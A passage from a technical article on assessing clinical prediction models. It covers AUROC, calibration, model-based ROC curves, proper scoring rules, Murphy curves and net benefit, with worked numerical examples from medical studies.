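The 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.731 is therefore 0.70 to 0.76. When the AUROC is close to 1, an interval calculated this way can extend past 1. *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1* (Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a logit transformation that prevents this.

The shape of the ROC curve is harder to estimate than the area under it. Verbakel and colleagues simulated 100 curves that all had an area of 0.75, and the shapes differed considerably even with 500 people per curve. They conclude that the plot adds little to the AUROC, particularly if it does not show the predicted risk at each point.

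### The expected AUROC of a calibrated model

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, but calibration constrains the AUROC. If a model is calibrated, we can calculate its expected AUROC from the predicted risks alone, because they give the expected number of events at each risk level.

Take two random people with predicted risks p and p′, where p is the higher. The chance that only the higher-risk person has the event is p(1 − p′), and the chance that only the lower-risk person does is p′(1 − p). The first chance exceeds the second by p − p′. Averaging over all such pairs in a large population gives

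expected AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4m(1 − m)),

where m is the average predicted risk and D is the average absolute difference between the predicted risks of two random people.

For the invented model, m is 0.26 and D is

2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.196,

which gives an expected AUROC of 0.5 + 0.196/0.770 ≈ 0.755. The actual AUROC is lower, 0.731, because the 0.3 and 0.6 groups have more similar event proportions than the model predicts.

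The formula shows why no fixed AUROC separates good models from bad ones. A calibrated model has an AUROC of 0.833 if its predicted risks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but only 0.604 if they are spread evenly between 10% and 30%. These values hold even if every prediction is the patient's true risk, in which case no other model with the same inputs could do better for these patients.

### The model-based ROC curve

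Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, apply the same idea to the whole ROC curve. An ordinary ROC curve is based on how many people with and without the event fall above each cut-off. The model-based curve uses predicted risks instead of the outcomes, so a person with predicted risk p counts as a fraction p of an event and 1 − p of a non-event. In the invented data, with a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.6, the sensitivity is 100/270 = 0.37 on the ordinary curve and 120/260 = 0.46 on the model-based curve.

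The area under the model-based curve is the expected AUROC from the formula above. If the model is calibrated, the model-based and observed curves coincide in a large sample. Comparing them helps to explain why the AUROC differs between the development data and a validation sample. The difference between the development and model-based AUROCs reflects a change in case mix, and the difference between the model-based and observed AUROCs reflects miscalibration.

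Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one normally distributed predictor. In the validation population, the predictor can vary half as much as before, have half the effect on the outcome, or both.

| Validation population | Observed AUROC | Model-based AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same as development | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Patients more alike | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Predictor has a weaker effect | 0.641 | 0.740 |
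| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 |

Exact calculation gives 0.634 instead of 0.641 and 0.570 instead of 0.584, which does not affect the comparison. The observed AUROC is the same in the second and third rows. In the second, the model still predicts the true risks and needs no change. In the third, its predictions are too extreme, which can be detected because the model-based curve does not change.

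A gap between the two curves does not always mean that the model has got worse. In the second hospital for the invented model, the three risk groups have the same observed proportions as before but contain 200, 300 and 500 people. The observed AUROC falls from 0.731 to 0.653 and the model-based AUROC from 0.755 to 0.721. Case mix directly accounts for 0.034 of the 0.078 drop in observed AUROC. The remaining 0.044 also comes from case mix, but less directly, because the two groups with wrong predictions now make up 80% of the patients instead of 50%.

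Sadatsafavi and colleagues also use the comparison to test calibration. They prove that, for a model with continuous predictions, moderate calibration holds if the average prediction is right and the two curves are identical in the population. Both conditions are necessary because, for example, multiplying every predicted odds by the same number makes the average prediction wrong but barely separates the curves. The test simulates outcomes from the predicted risks many times and checks how often chance alone produces gaps as large as those observed. In one simulated scenario, the predictions were wrong in an S-shaped pattern that left the calibration slope unchanged. With 1,000 people, the test detected this more than 99% of the time, compared with 22% for the likelihood-ratio test of the intercept and slope.

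They applied the method to two models for predicting flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which they developed on 1,074 patients in one trial and tested on 832 in another. For flare-ups of any severity, the model-based curve lay close to the development curve, but the observed curve did not. The loss of discrimination therefore came from miscalibration rather than a different mix of patients.

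For severe flare-ups, the AUROC was 0.69 in both trials and the model-based AUROC was 0.71. The combined test gave a p-value of 0.20, but this is weak evidence of good calibration. The average predicted risk was 10.7%, but 8.8% of patients had a severe flare-up, an O:E ratio of 0.82. With 73 events, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.66 to 1.02, so the model may overpredict severe flare-ups by up to 50%, even though its AUROC did not change.

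### How much the AUROC varies between validations

van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, measured how much a model's AUROC changes from one setting to another. They used a registry of models for cardiovascular disease and analysed 469 models with 1,603 external validations. On average, the true AUROC of a model had a standard deviation of 0.055 between settings, over and above the chance variation within each study.

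If the AUROC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% range for the next hospital extends at least 0.1 either side of the average. More validation studies estimate the average more precisely but do not reduce the differences between hospitals. A model with an average AUROC of 0.7 could have 0.6 at one hospital and 0.8 at another.

The preprint of *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024) reports that CRUSADE, a model for heart patients, had an AUROC of 0.82 (interval 0.77 to 0.87) in its first external validation. After nine validations, the pooled AUROC was 0.69 (interval 0.63 to 0.76), and the two intervals do not overlap. The prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.50 to 0.89.

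Half of the 469 models in the registry had only one external validation, which gives no information about how AUROC varies between settings. With two or three, standard meta-analysis often estimates this variation as zero, because chance alone could explain the differences. Van Leeuwen and colleagues instead use the variation across the registry as a starting point for each model. In cross-validation, the resulting prediction intervals contained the next AUROC nearly as often as they should.

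The models in the registry date from 1990 to 2015 and cover one field of medicine, so the figure of 0.055 may not apply elsewhere. The study also doesn't show why the AUROCs differ. Case mix could explain much of the difference, since halving the spread of a predictor lowered the AUROC by about 0.1 in the example of Sadatsafavi and colleagues. Readers could often tell whether it does if validation studies reported the model-based AUROC next to the observed one.

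*Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* pooled 35 AUROC estimates from different models into an average of 0.794, with a prediction interval of 0.512 to 0.934. That interval reflects differences between models as well as between hospitals, so it does not describe any single model.

### A fixed set of results

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every validation study report the AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the event. They consider the O:E ratio, the calibration slope, the ICI and the Brier score acceptable but not essential. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the journal version, makes the same recommendation.

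This approach works best for a hospital that is considering one particular model, because it can respond to each result differently. If the AUROC is low, the hospital can look for better predictors. If the calibration curve is away from the diagonal, it can recalibrate the model or find out what differs about the patients or the measurements. Net benefit shows whether using the model should lead to better decisions. The fourth plot shows the spread of predictions that the AUROC reduces to one number. For ADNEX, most women with a benign tumour had a very low predicted risk, while women with cancer had moderate to high risks spread over a wider range.

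The set of measures does not determine which of two models is better when one has the higher AUROC and the other has the better calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that overall measures such as the Brier score are more convenient for this comparison.

### One proper score

A strictly proper score, such as the Brier score or log loss, combines discrimination and calibration in a single number, so it is suitable for choosing between models on the same patients when the models will be used without modification. The AUROC is a poor substitute because it can rank models differently from a proper score even when both models are calibrated.

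Suppose 20% of a population has an event, and two calibrated models predict each person's risk. The "rule-in" model assigns a risk of 92% to a tenth of the population and 12% to everyone else. The "rule-out" model assigns a risk of 0% to half of the population and 40% to the other half.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-in | 0.725 | 0.102 | 0.358 |
| Rule-out | 0.813 | 0.120 | 0.337 |

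For calibrated models on the same patients, the AUROC depends on the average absolute difference between predicted risks, while the Brier score depends on their variance. A small group with extreme predictions adds more to the variance than to the average difference. The table also shows the main weakness of relying on one proper score, since the rule-out model has the better log loss and the rule-in model has the better Brier score.

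For example, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* compares several agencies' daily solar flare forecasts for 577 days. Flares of class C1.0 or above, which include minor flares, occurred on 30% of those days.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | Miscalibration (Brier) | Discrimination (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
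| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | infinite | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Brier score ranks the Korean forecast above the Irish one, but log loss ranks the Korean forecast last. Recalibration could lower the Irish Brier score to about 0.159, while the Korean score could not fall below 0.177, and the Brier score alone does not show this. For rarer, stronger flares, the forecast with the best Brier score gave only probabilities of 0 and 1. It had an infinite log loss and would be useless to anyone who needed to know how likely a flare was.

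### Three linked plots

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* proposes showing three plots side by side: a calibration curve from isotonic regression, an ROC curve and a Murphy curve. The Murphy curve shows overall performance at every decision threshold. Suppose people act when the predicted risk is above a threshold t. The height of the curve at t is

2t × (share of false positives) + 2(1 − t) × (share of false negatives).

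At t = 0.5, the height of the curve is the proportion of people the model misclassifies. The area under the whole curve is the Brier score, which we can check on the invented data. For thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3, there are 280 false positives and 50 false negatives among the 1,000 people, so the height at 0.2 is 0.4 × 0.28 + 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.192. The area is 0.0073 between 0 and 0.1, 0.0384 between 0.1 and 0.3, 0.0831 between 0.3 and 0.6, and 0.0432 between 0.6 and 1. These add up to 0.172, the model's Brier score.

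If one model's Murphy curve is never above another's, that model is at least as good on every proper score, so there is no need to choose a particular score. If the curves cross, the better model depends on the user's decision threshold. The rule-out model has the lower Murphy curve at thresholds below 0.27, and the rule-in model has the lower curve between 0.27 and 0.92. Among the solar forecasts, the Irish one has the lower curve up to a threshold of about 0.3, and the Korean one does above 0.5.

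If two models are calibrated, their ROC curves cross as many times as their Murphy curves do. So if the ROC curves of two calibrated models do not cross, the model with the higher curve is better for every decision, and comparing AUROCs is safe. If two models have the same ROC curve, any difference between their Murphy curves comes from calibration.

The plots become unreadable with many models, as in a contest to predict social outcomes such as eviction, where 160 teams and nine benchmarks provided forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* suggests first plotting each model as a single point, with miscalibration on one axis and discrimination on the other, and drawing the three plots only for the most interesting models. In medicine, many validation samples are also too small to show the shape of the curves reliably, so two ROC curves may cross in the sample but not in the population.

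### The precision–recall dispute

When an event is rare, some researchers recommend replacing the ROC curve with a precision–recall curve, which plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall). The area under this curve (AUPRC) summarizes it.

A model can have a high AUROC even when the large majority of its alarms are false. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX identified 95% of the women with cancer and wrongly labelled 36% of the other women as high risk. With a prevalence of 49%, 72% of the women it labelled high risk had cancer. If the prevalence were 1% and both error rates stayed the same, that share would be under 3%. The AUROC would still be 0.911, while the AUPRC would fall sharply. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* therefore advises that the AUPRC is often more informative when events are much rarer than non-events.

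Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUROC is not misleading, because it measures only discrimination. The AUPRC is lower for rare events because it measures something different. A model that ranks people at random has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.30 is much better than random at a prevalence of 1% but worse than random at 49%. The AUPRC also ignores true negatives, the people a model correctly spares from treatment. Missing a rare event does not necessarily cause serious harm, either. *Abnormality prediction and forecasting of laboratory values from electrocardiogram signals* uses the AUROC for unbalanced data, citing recent research in its favour.

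Both sides are right about what happens to the numbers. But supporters of precision–recall curves are worried about decisions, which the AUPRC addresses only indirectly because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. The positive predictive value at the threshold in use shows the false alarms directly, and net benefit also weighs them against the events found. The AUPRC is easier to justify when true negatives have no clear definition, as when software marks suspicious spots on a scan. Van Calster and colleagues exclude such uses from their criticism.

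### What published studies report

Most published studies give an AUROC. Verbakel and colleagues examined 86 external validations published between 2002 and 2018, of which 80 reported an AUROC. Of the 53 that showed an ROC curve, only one marked several thresholds on it. *The use of machine learning to predict pharmacological therapy in gestational diabetes*, a review of 44 models, found an AUROC for 42 of them, sensitivity and specificity for 16, and predictive values for 11. Van Calster and colleagues cite reviews of covid-19 models, cancer models and machine learning models in which studies reported discrimination more often than calibration.

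TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 guideline for reporting prediction model studies. According to *Ten key considerations*, its item 12e recommends reporting clinical utility as well as discrimination and calibration. The article also recommends reporting the F1 score, accuracy and balanced accuracy, but at most thresholds doctors use, these measures can favour a model whose risk estimates are wrong.

Readers can sometimes check part of a model's calibration themselves. If a paper gives the average predicted risk and the number of events, they can calculate the O:E ratio by dividing the observed event rate by the average predicted risk. If it includes a histogram of the predicted risks, they can roughly estimate the expected AUROC and compare it with the reported one. A reported AUROC well below the expected one suggests that the predictions are too extreme.

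## When does miscalibration change decisions?

AUROCs and calibration curves do not show whether wrong predicted risks lead to wrong treatment. For example, a surgeon might operate when a woman's risk of cancer is at least 10%. If a model predicts a risk of 80% when her true risk is 60%, it misinforms her, but she would probably have the same operation either way. If it predicts 8% when her true risk is 12%, she may miss an operation she needs.

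### From harm and benefit to a threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating a person who has the event, and C the harm of treating a person who does not. "Treatment" can mean any action, such as an operation, a biopsy or a referral. For a person with true risk q, the expected gain from treatment is

qB − (1 − q)C,

which is positive when q/(1 − q) is greater than C/B. The decision threshold t is the risk at which benefit and harm balance:

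t/(1 − t) = C/B.

The 10% threshold for ADNEX corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so using it treats one missed cancer as being as bad as nine false alarms. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to the 2013 American guideline that recommended statins from a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5%. That threshold implies that statins benefit someone who would otherwise have the event about 12 times as much as they harm someone who would not.

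The threshold therefore depends on the treatment and cannot be determined from a validation sample. Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing the cut-off with the highest Youden index because this assumes that sensitivity and specificity matter equally. Doctors can also reasonably disagree about the threshold. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each needed one, while a 40% threshold accepts up to 1.5.

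### Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit uses the threshold twice, to decide who gets treated and to weigh the mistakes:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n people. A net benefit of 0.05 is worth as much as finding 50 events per 1,000 people without treating anyone unnecessarily.

A model has to beat two strategies that need no model. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. Treating everybody has a net benefit of

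prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive when the threshold is below the prevalence and negative when it is above. A decision curve plots the net benefit of the model and of both strategies over the range of reasonable thresholds.

At a threshold of 0.35, each false positive cancels 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54 of a true positive. In the invented model, only the 200 people with a predicted risk of 0.6 qualify for treatment. Half of them have the event, so the net benefit is 0.1 − 0.54 × 0.1 ≈ 0.046. If the predicted risks are corrected to the observed 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the 300 people in the middle group also qualify. This gives 220 true and 280 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.069. Correcting the miscalibration therefore adds 23 net true positives per 1,000 people.

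| Threshold | Model as given | Corrected risks | Treat all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| 0.35 | 0.046 | 0.069 | −0.123 |
| 0.45 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −0.327 |
| 0.55 | −0.022 | 0 | −0.622 |

Correcting this model's predictions changes who gets treated only at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4 and between 0.5 and 0.6. In the first range, the uncorrected model wrongly leaves the middle group untreated, and in the second, it treats the top group unnecessarily.

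The cost for each person also has a simple formula. Treating someone with true risk q changes the total number of net true positives by

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The 300 people in the middle group each lose (0.4 − 0.35)/0.65 ≈ 0.077, for a total of about 23. The total loss from miscalibration thus depends on how many people it puts on the wrong side of the threshold and how far their actual risk is from the threshold.

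### Why the error in ADNEX cost so little at 10%

ADNEX underestimated the risk of cancer substantially, with an O:E ratio of 1.23. At a threshold of 10% it still had 414 true positives and 164 false positives among the 894 women, so its net benefit was

414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443.

Treating all the women would have given 0.428. Recalibration raised the model's net benefit only to 0.444.

Recalibration moved 118 women, or 13% of the sample, above the 10% threshold. Of these, 13 had cancer and 105 did not. Their 11% risk is barely above the threshold, so operating on them is only slightly better than not operating. The gain is 13 − 105/9 ≈ 1.3 net true positives.

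No other recalibration could have done much better at this threshold. Van Calster and colleagues also calculated the expected cost, which counts 9 for each missed cancer and 1 for each unnecessary operation, at the cut-off that minimizes it. The minimum was 0.355 per woman on average, at a cut-off of 6% for the original risks and 15% for the recalibrated ones. Dividing this by 9 and subtracting the result from the prevalence gives a net benefit of 0.446, the highest that any correction that keeps the women in the same order can reach in these data.

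The result could differ at a threshold of 40%, the highest that clinicians considered reasonable. If the calibration intercept of 0.81 applies to every woman, those with a predicted risk of 30% have an actual risk of about 49%. Wrongly leaving one of these women without advanced surgery would lose (0.49 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.15 net true positives, about 13 times the loss for each woman who crossed the 10% threshold.

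### When a model is worse than no model

At a threshold of 0.55, the hypothetical model's net benefit was negative, so doctors would do better treating nobody. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is below that of treating everybody or treating nobody. They simulated 500,000 people per scenario, varied the AUROC and the prevalence, and distorted calibrated risks by changing the intercept or slope on the logit scale.

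Harm occurred when models underestimated risk at a threshold below the prevalence and when they overestimated risk at a threshold above it. When the threshold is below the prevalence, treating everybody is better than treating nobody, so a model can help only by identifying people who can safely go without treatment, and one that underestimates risk identifies too many. When the threshold is above the prevalence, treating nobody is better, so a model can help only by identifying people who need treatment, and one that overestimates risk identifies too many.

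Predictions that are too extreme can do harm at both ends of the risk range, because low risks are too low and high risks too high. Predictions that are too moderate lowered net benefit but never made a model harmful. They move estimates towards the average risk, so at worst everybody gets the treatment they would have got without a model. Miscalibration did less damage when the AUROC was high. This helps explain why ADNEX, which underestimated risk at a threshold far below the prevalence, still did better than treating everybody.

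Van Calster and Vickers found the same patterns in real data. They developed a model on 150 Norwegian men treated with chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It predicted whether the remaining lymph nodes contained only benign tissue, in which case surgery has no benefit. Among 315 patients in Indiana, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and the calibration slope was 0.53. The model was worse than classifying everyone as benign at thresholds up to 0.15, and worse than classifying no one as benign between 0.65 and 0.90. The upper range is probably the relevant one, since a surgeon would want to be fairly sure that the tissue is benign before leaving it in place. Recalibration removed the harm, although the correction was estimated from the same 315 patients.

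A model with a slightly higher AUROC can lead to much worse decisions. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had validated on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771, while a version of the Framingham score had an AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham score would select 206. Only 8.7% of the men had an event, so the threshold was above the prevalence. At thresholds from around 20% upwards, using the Framingham score was worse than treating nobody.

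### How much calibration is enough?

Moderate calibration rules out this kind of harm. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues prove this in an appendix, and the formula for one person's contribution gives a shorter proof. If g(p) = p, everyone the model selects for treatment belongs to a group whose actual risk is at least t, so treating them cannot lower net benefit below 0. Everyone else belongs to a group whose actual risk is below t, so treating them too would reduce net benefit. At every threshold, the model is therefore at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one.

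A model with a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 can still lead to worse decisions than treating everybody. The model in the earlier example of 1,200 people meets both conditions, but the observed proportions were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 for predicted risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At a threshold of 0.25, the lowest group goes untreated, even though 30% of its members have the event. The model's net benefit is 0.317, compared with 0.333 for treating everybody.

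Moderate calibration does not guarantee the best decisions, either. In the population where carriers of a marker have a risk of 0.5 and others have a risk of 0.1, the model predicts 0.3 for everyone. At a threshold of 0.2, using the model means treating everyone, for a net benefit of 0.125. Treating only the carriers would give 0.188. The calibration curve lies on the diagonal, so the loss of 62 net true positives per 1,000 people comes entirely from grouping loss.

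When a decision depends on a single risk threshold, calibration matters only near that threshold. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the event proportion rises with the predicted risk, a model has the highest net benefit achievable by recalibration exactly when it is calibrated at the threshold. Ordinary logistic recalibration does not target the threshold. In the invented data, it raises the middle group's predicted risk from 0.3 to 0.312, so at a threshold of 0.35 those 300 people still go untreated and the decisions do not improve.

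Mishra and colleagues propose two alternatives, one that gives more weight to people whose actual risk is near the threshold and one that restricts the fit to corrections that give a high net benefit. In part of a multi-ethnic cohort, both gave the American risk calculator behind the statin guideline a higher estimated net benefit than existing methods did. The weighted method effectively uses less data, so its estimates vary more.

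### Proper scores as averages over thresholds

Decisions at a single threshold also explain what the Brier score and log loss measure. The threshold loss at t is half the height of the Murphy curve:

loss(t) = (1 − t) × FN/n + t × FP/n,

where FN is the number of false negatives. Since TP/n equals the prevalence minus FN/n, the formula for net benefit becomes

net benefit = prevalence − loss(t)/(1 − t).

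For the invented model at a threshold of 0.35, the loss is 0.65 × 0.17 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.1455, so the net benefit is 0.27 − 0.1455/0.65 = 0.046, as before. At any one threshold, net benefit and threshold loss rank models on the same sample in the same order.

Every proper score is a weighted integral of these losses over all thresholds. This gives the same family of rules that Savage's domes generate. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that proper scoring rules and simple choices between two actions are both special cases of one general method of comparing forecasters. Plaud and colleagues give the weight at threshold t as 2 for the Brier score and 1/(t(1 − t)) for log loss.

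The weights can be checked for a person who has the event. This person goes untreated at every threshold t above the predicted risk p, with a loss of 1 − t at each, so the penalty is the integral of the weighted losses from p to 1. For the Brier score, this is the integral of 2(1 − t), which equals (1 − p)². For log loss, the factor 1 − t cancels, leaving the integral of 1/t, which equals −log p.

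The Brier score gives thresholds between 1% and 10% slightly less total weight than thresholds between 45% and 55%. Log loss gives the lower range about six times as much weight as the upper range. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 equals 1 − 2 × loss(0.5), so it puts all its weight on that threshold.

### Does the Brier score measure clinical usefulness?

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) makes its case mainly with the example of a surgeon who wants to know whether a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, as it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm and missing the spread means a recurrence, so the risk threshold for removing them should be low. The paper compares a test with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a test with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and models with an AUROC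 of 0.75. The Brier scores below count a positive test as a predicted risk of 1 and a negative test as 0.

| Option | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Treat all | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat none | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
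| Model with risks too high | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Model with risks too low | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |

At a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test is the best option, but its Brier score is far worse than the specific test's. The Brier score is also better for treating nobody than for treating everybody, and better for the model that underestimates risk than for the one that overestimates it. But at 5% and 10%, the underestimating model is worse than treating everybody, which is the first kind of harm that Van Calster and Vickers describe.

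The threshold losses explain the disagreement. The sensitive test has the lower loss at thresholds below 20%, and the specific test has the lower loss above 20%. Because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, the specific test's advantage over the upper four-fifths of the scale outweighs the sensitive test's advantage below 20%. But losses at thresholds a surgeon would never use, such as 60%, are irrelevant to that surgeon's decisions.

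Assel and colleagues accept the Brier score as an overall measure of prediction quality and use it themselves in the early stages of model development. They object to using it to decide whether doctors should adopt a model, as one fertility study did when it chose models by their Brier scores and recommended them for setting drug doses. They also acknowledge that net benefit assumes that the benefits and harms of treatment differ little between patients, apart from differences in preference.

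Defenders of proper scores reply that nobody may know the right threshold when a model is chosen. Doctors who prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, for example, use thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, consider uncertain thresholds the usual situation in practice. But they accept that averaging over the whole scale includes thresholds no doctor would use, so they propose averaging the threshold loss over a chosen range from a to b instead.

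The calculation needs no integration:

1. Replace every predicted risk below a with a, and every one above b with b.
2. Calculate the Brier score of these clipped predictions.
3. Clip the outcomes in the same way, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b, and subtract the Brier score that they would get as predictions.
4. Divide by b − a.

The result is twice the average threshold loss over the range. The article's formula omits the factor of 2, which does not affect rankings. In the invented data, with a range from 0.2 to 0.4, the clipped predictions have a score of 0.1770 and the clipped outcomes 0.1264. The difference divided by 0.2 is 0.253, so the average loss is 0.1265. Correcting the predicted risks lowers the average loss by 6%, to 0.119, and the full Brier score by 3%. The reduction is larger over the range because the range contains the thresholds at which the middle group goes untreated,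 while the full score also averages over many thresholds at which the correction changes no decisions.

Flores and colleagues also ask why one should not average net benefit over the range of thresholds. Net benefit sets the value of a true positive at 1 for every threshold. Patients may instead agree on how bad a missed cancer is but disagree about how bad the treatment is, and the threshold loss fits that case. If a missed event has a loss of 1 and treatment has a loss of t whether or not it is needed, treating a person with the event gains 1 − t and treating a person without it loses t. This interpretation assumes that treatment is equally burdensome for people with and without the event.

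When Flores and colleagues repeated the calculations of Assel and colleagues with a restricted range, the rankings closely followed net benefit at 5%. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) also proposes a Brier score intended to reflect clinical usefulness. The two sides therefore largely agree about the mathematics, and Assel and colleagues are right that a hospital cannot use the full Brier score to decide whether to adopt a model for a decision with a threshold of about 5%. The hospital can instead use a decision curve over the plausible thresholds, and if one model is best throughout the range, no averaging is needed. The restricted score is useful when the curves cross within the range, but it assumes that every threshold in the range is equally likely. The full Brier score or log loss makes more sense for developers who do not know which decisions their model will support.

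The choice of threshold range can reverse a ranking of models. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk, two logistic regressions and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They had adjusted one of the XGBoost models for a decision threshold of 2%. That model had the worst full Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best score when restricted to thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, 0.00055 compared with 0.00066. A clinic that uses the model only to decide who should be offered tamoxifen could reasonably prefer it, but should not use its predicted risks to tell women how likely they are to develop cancer.
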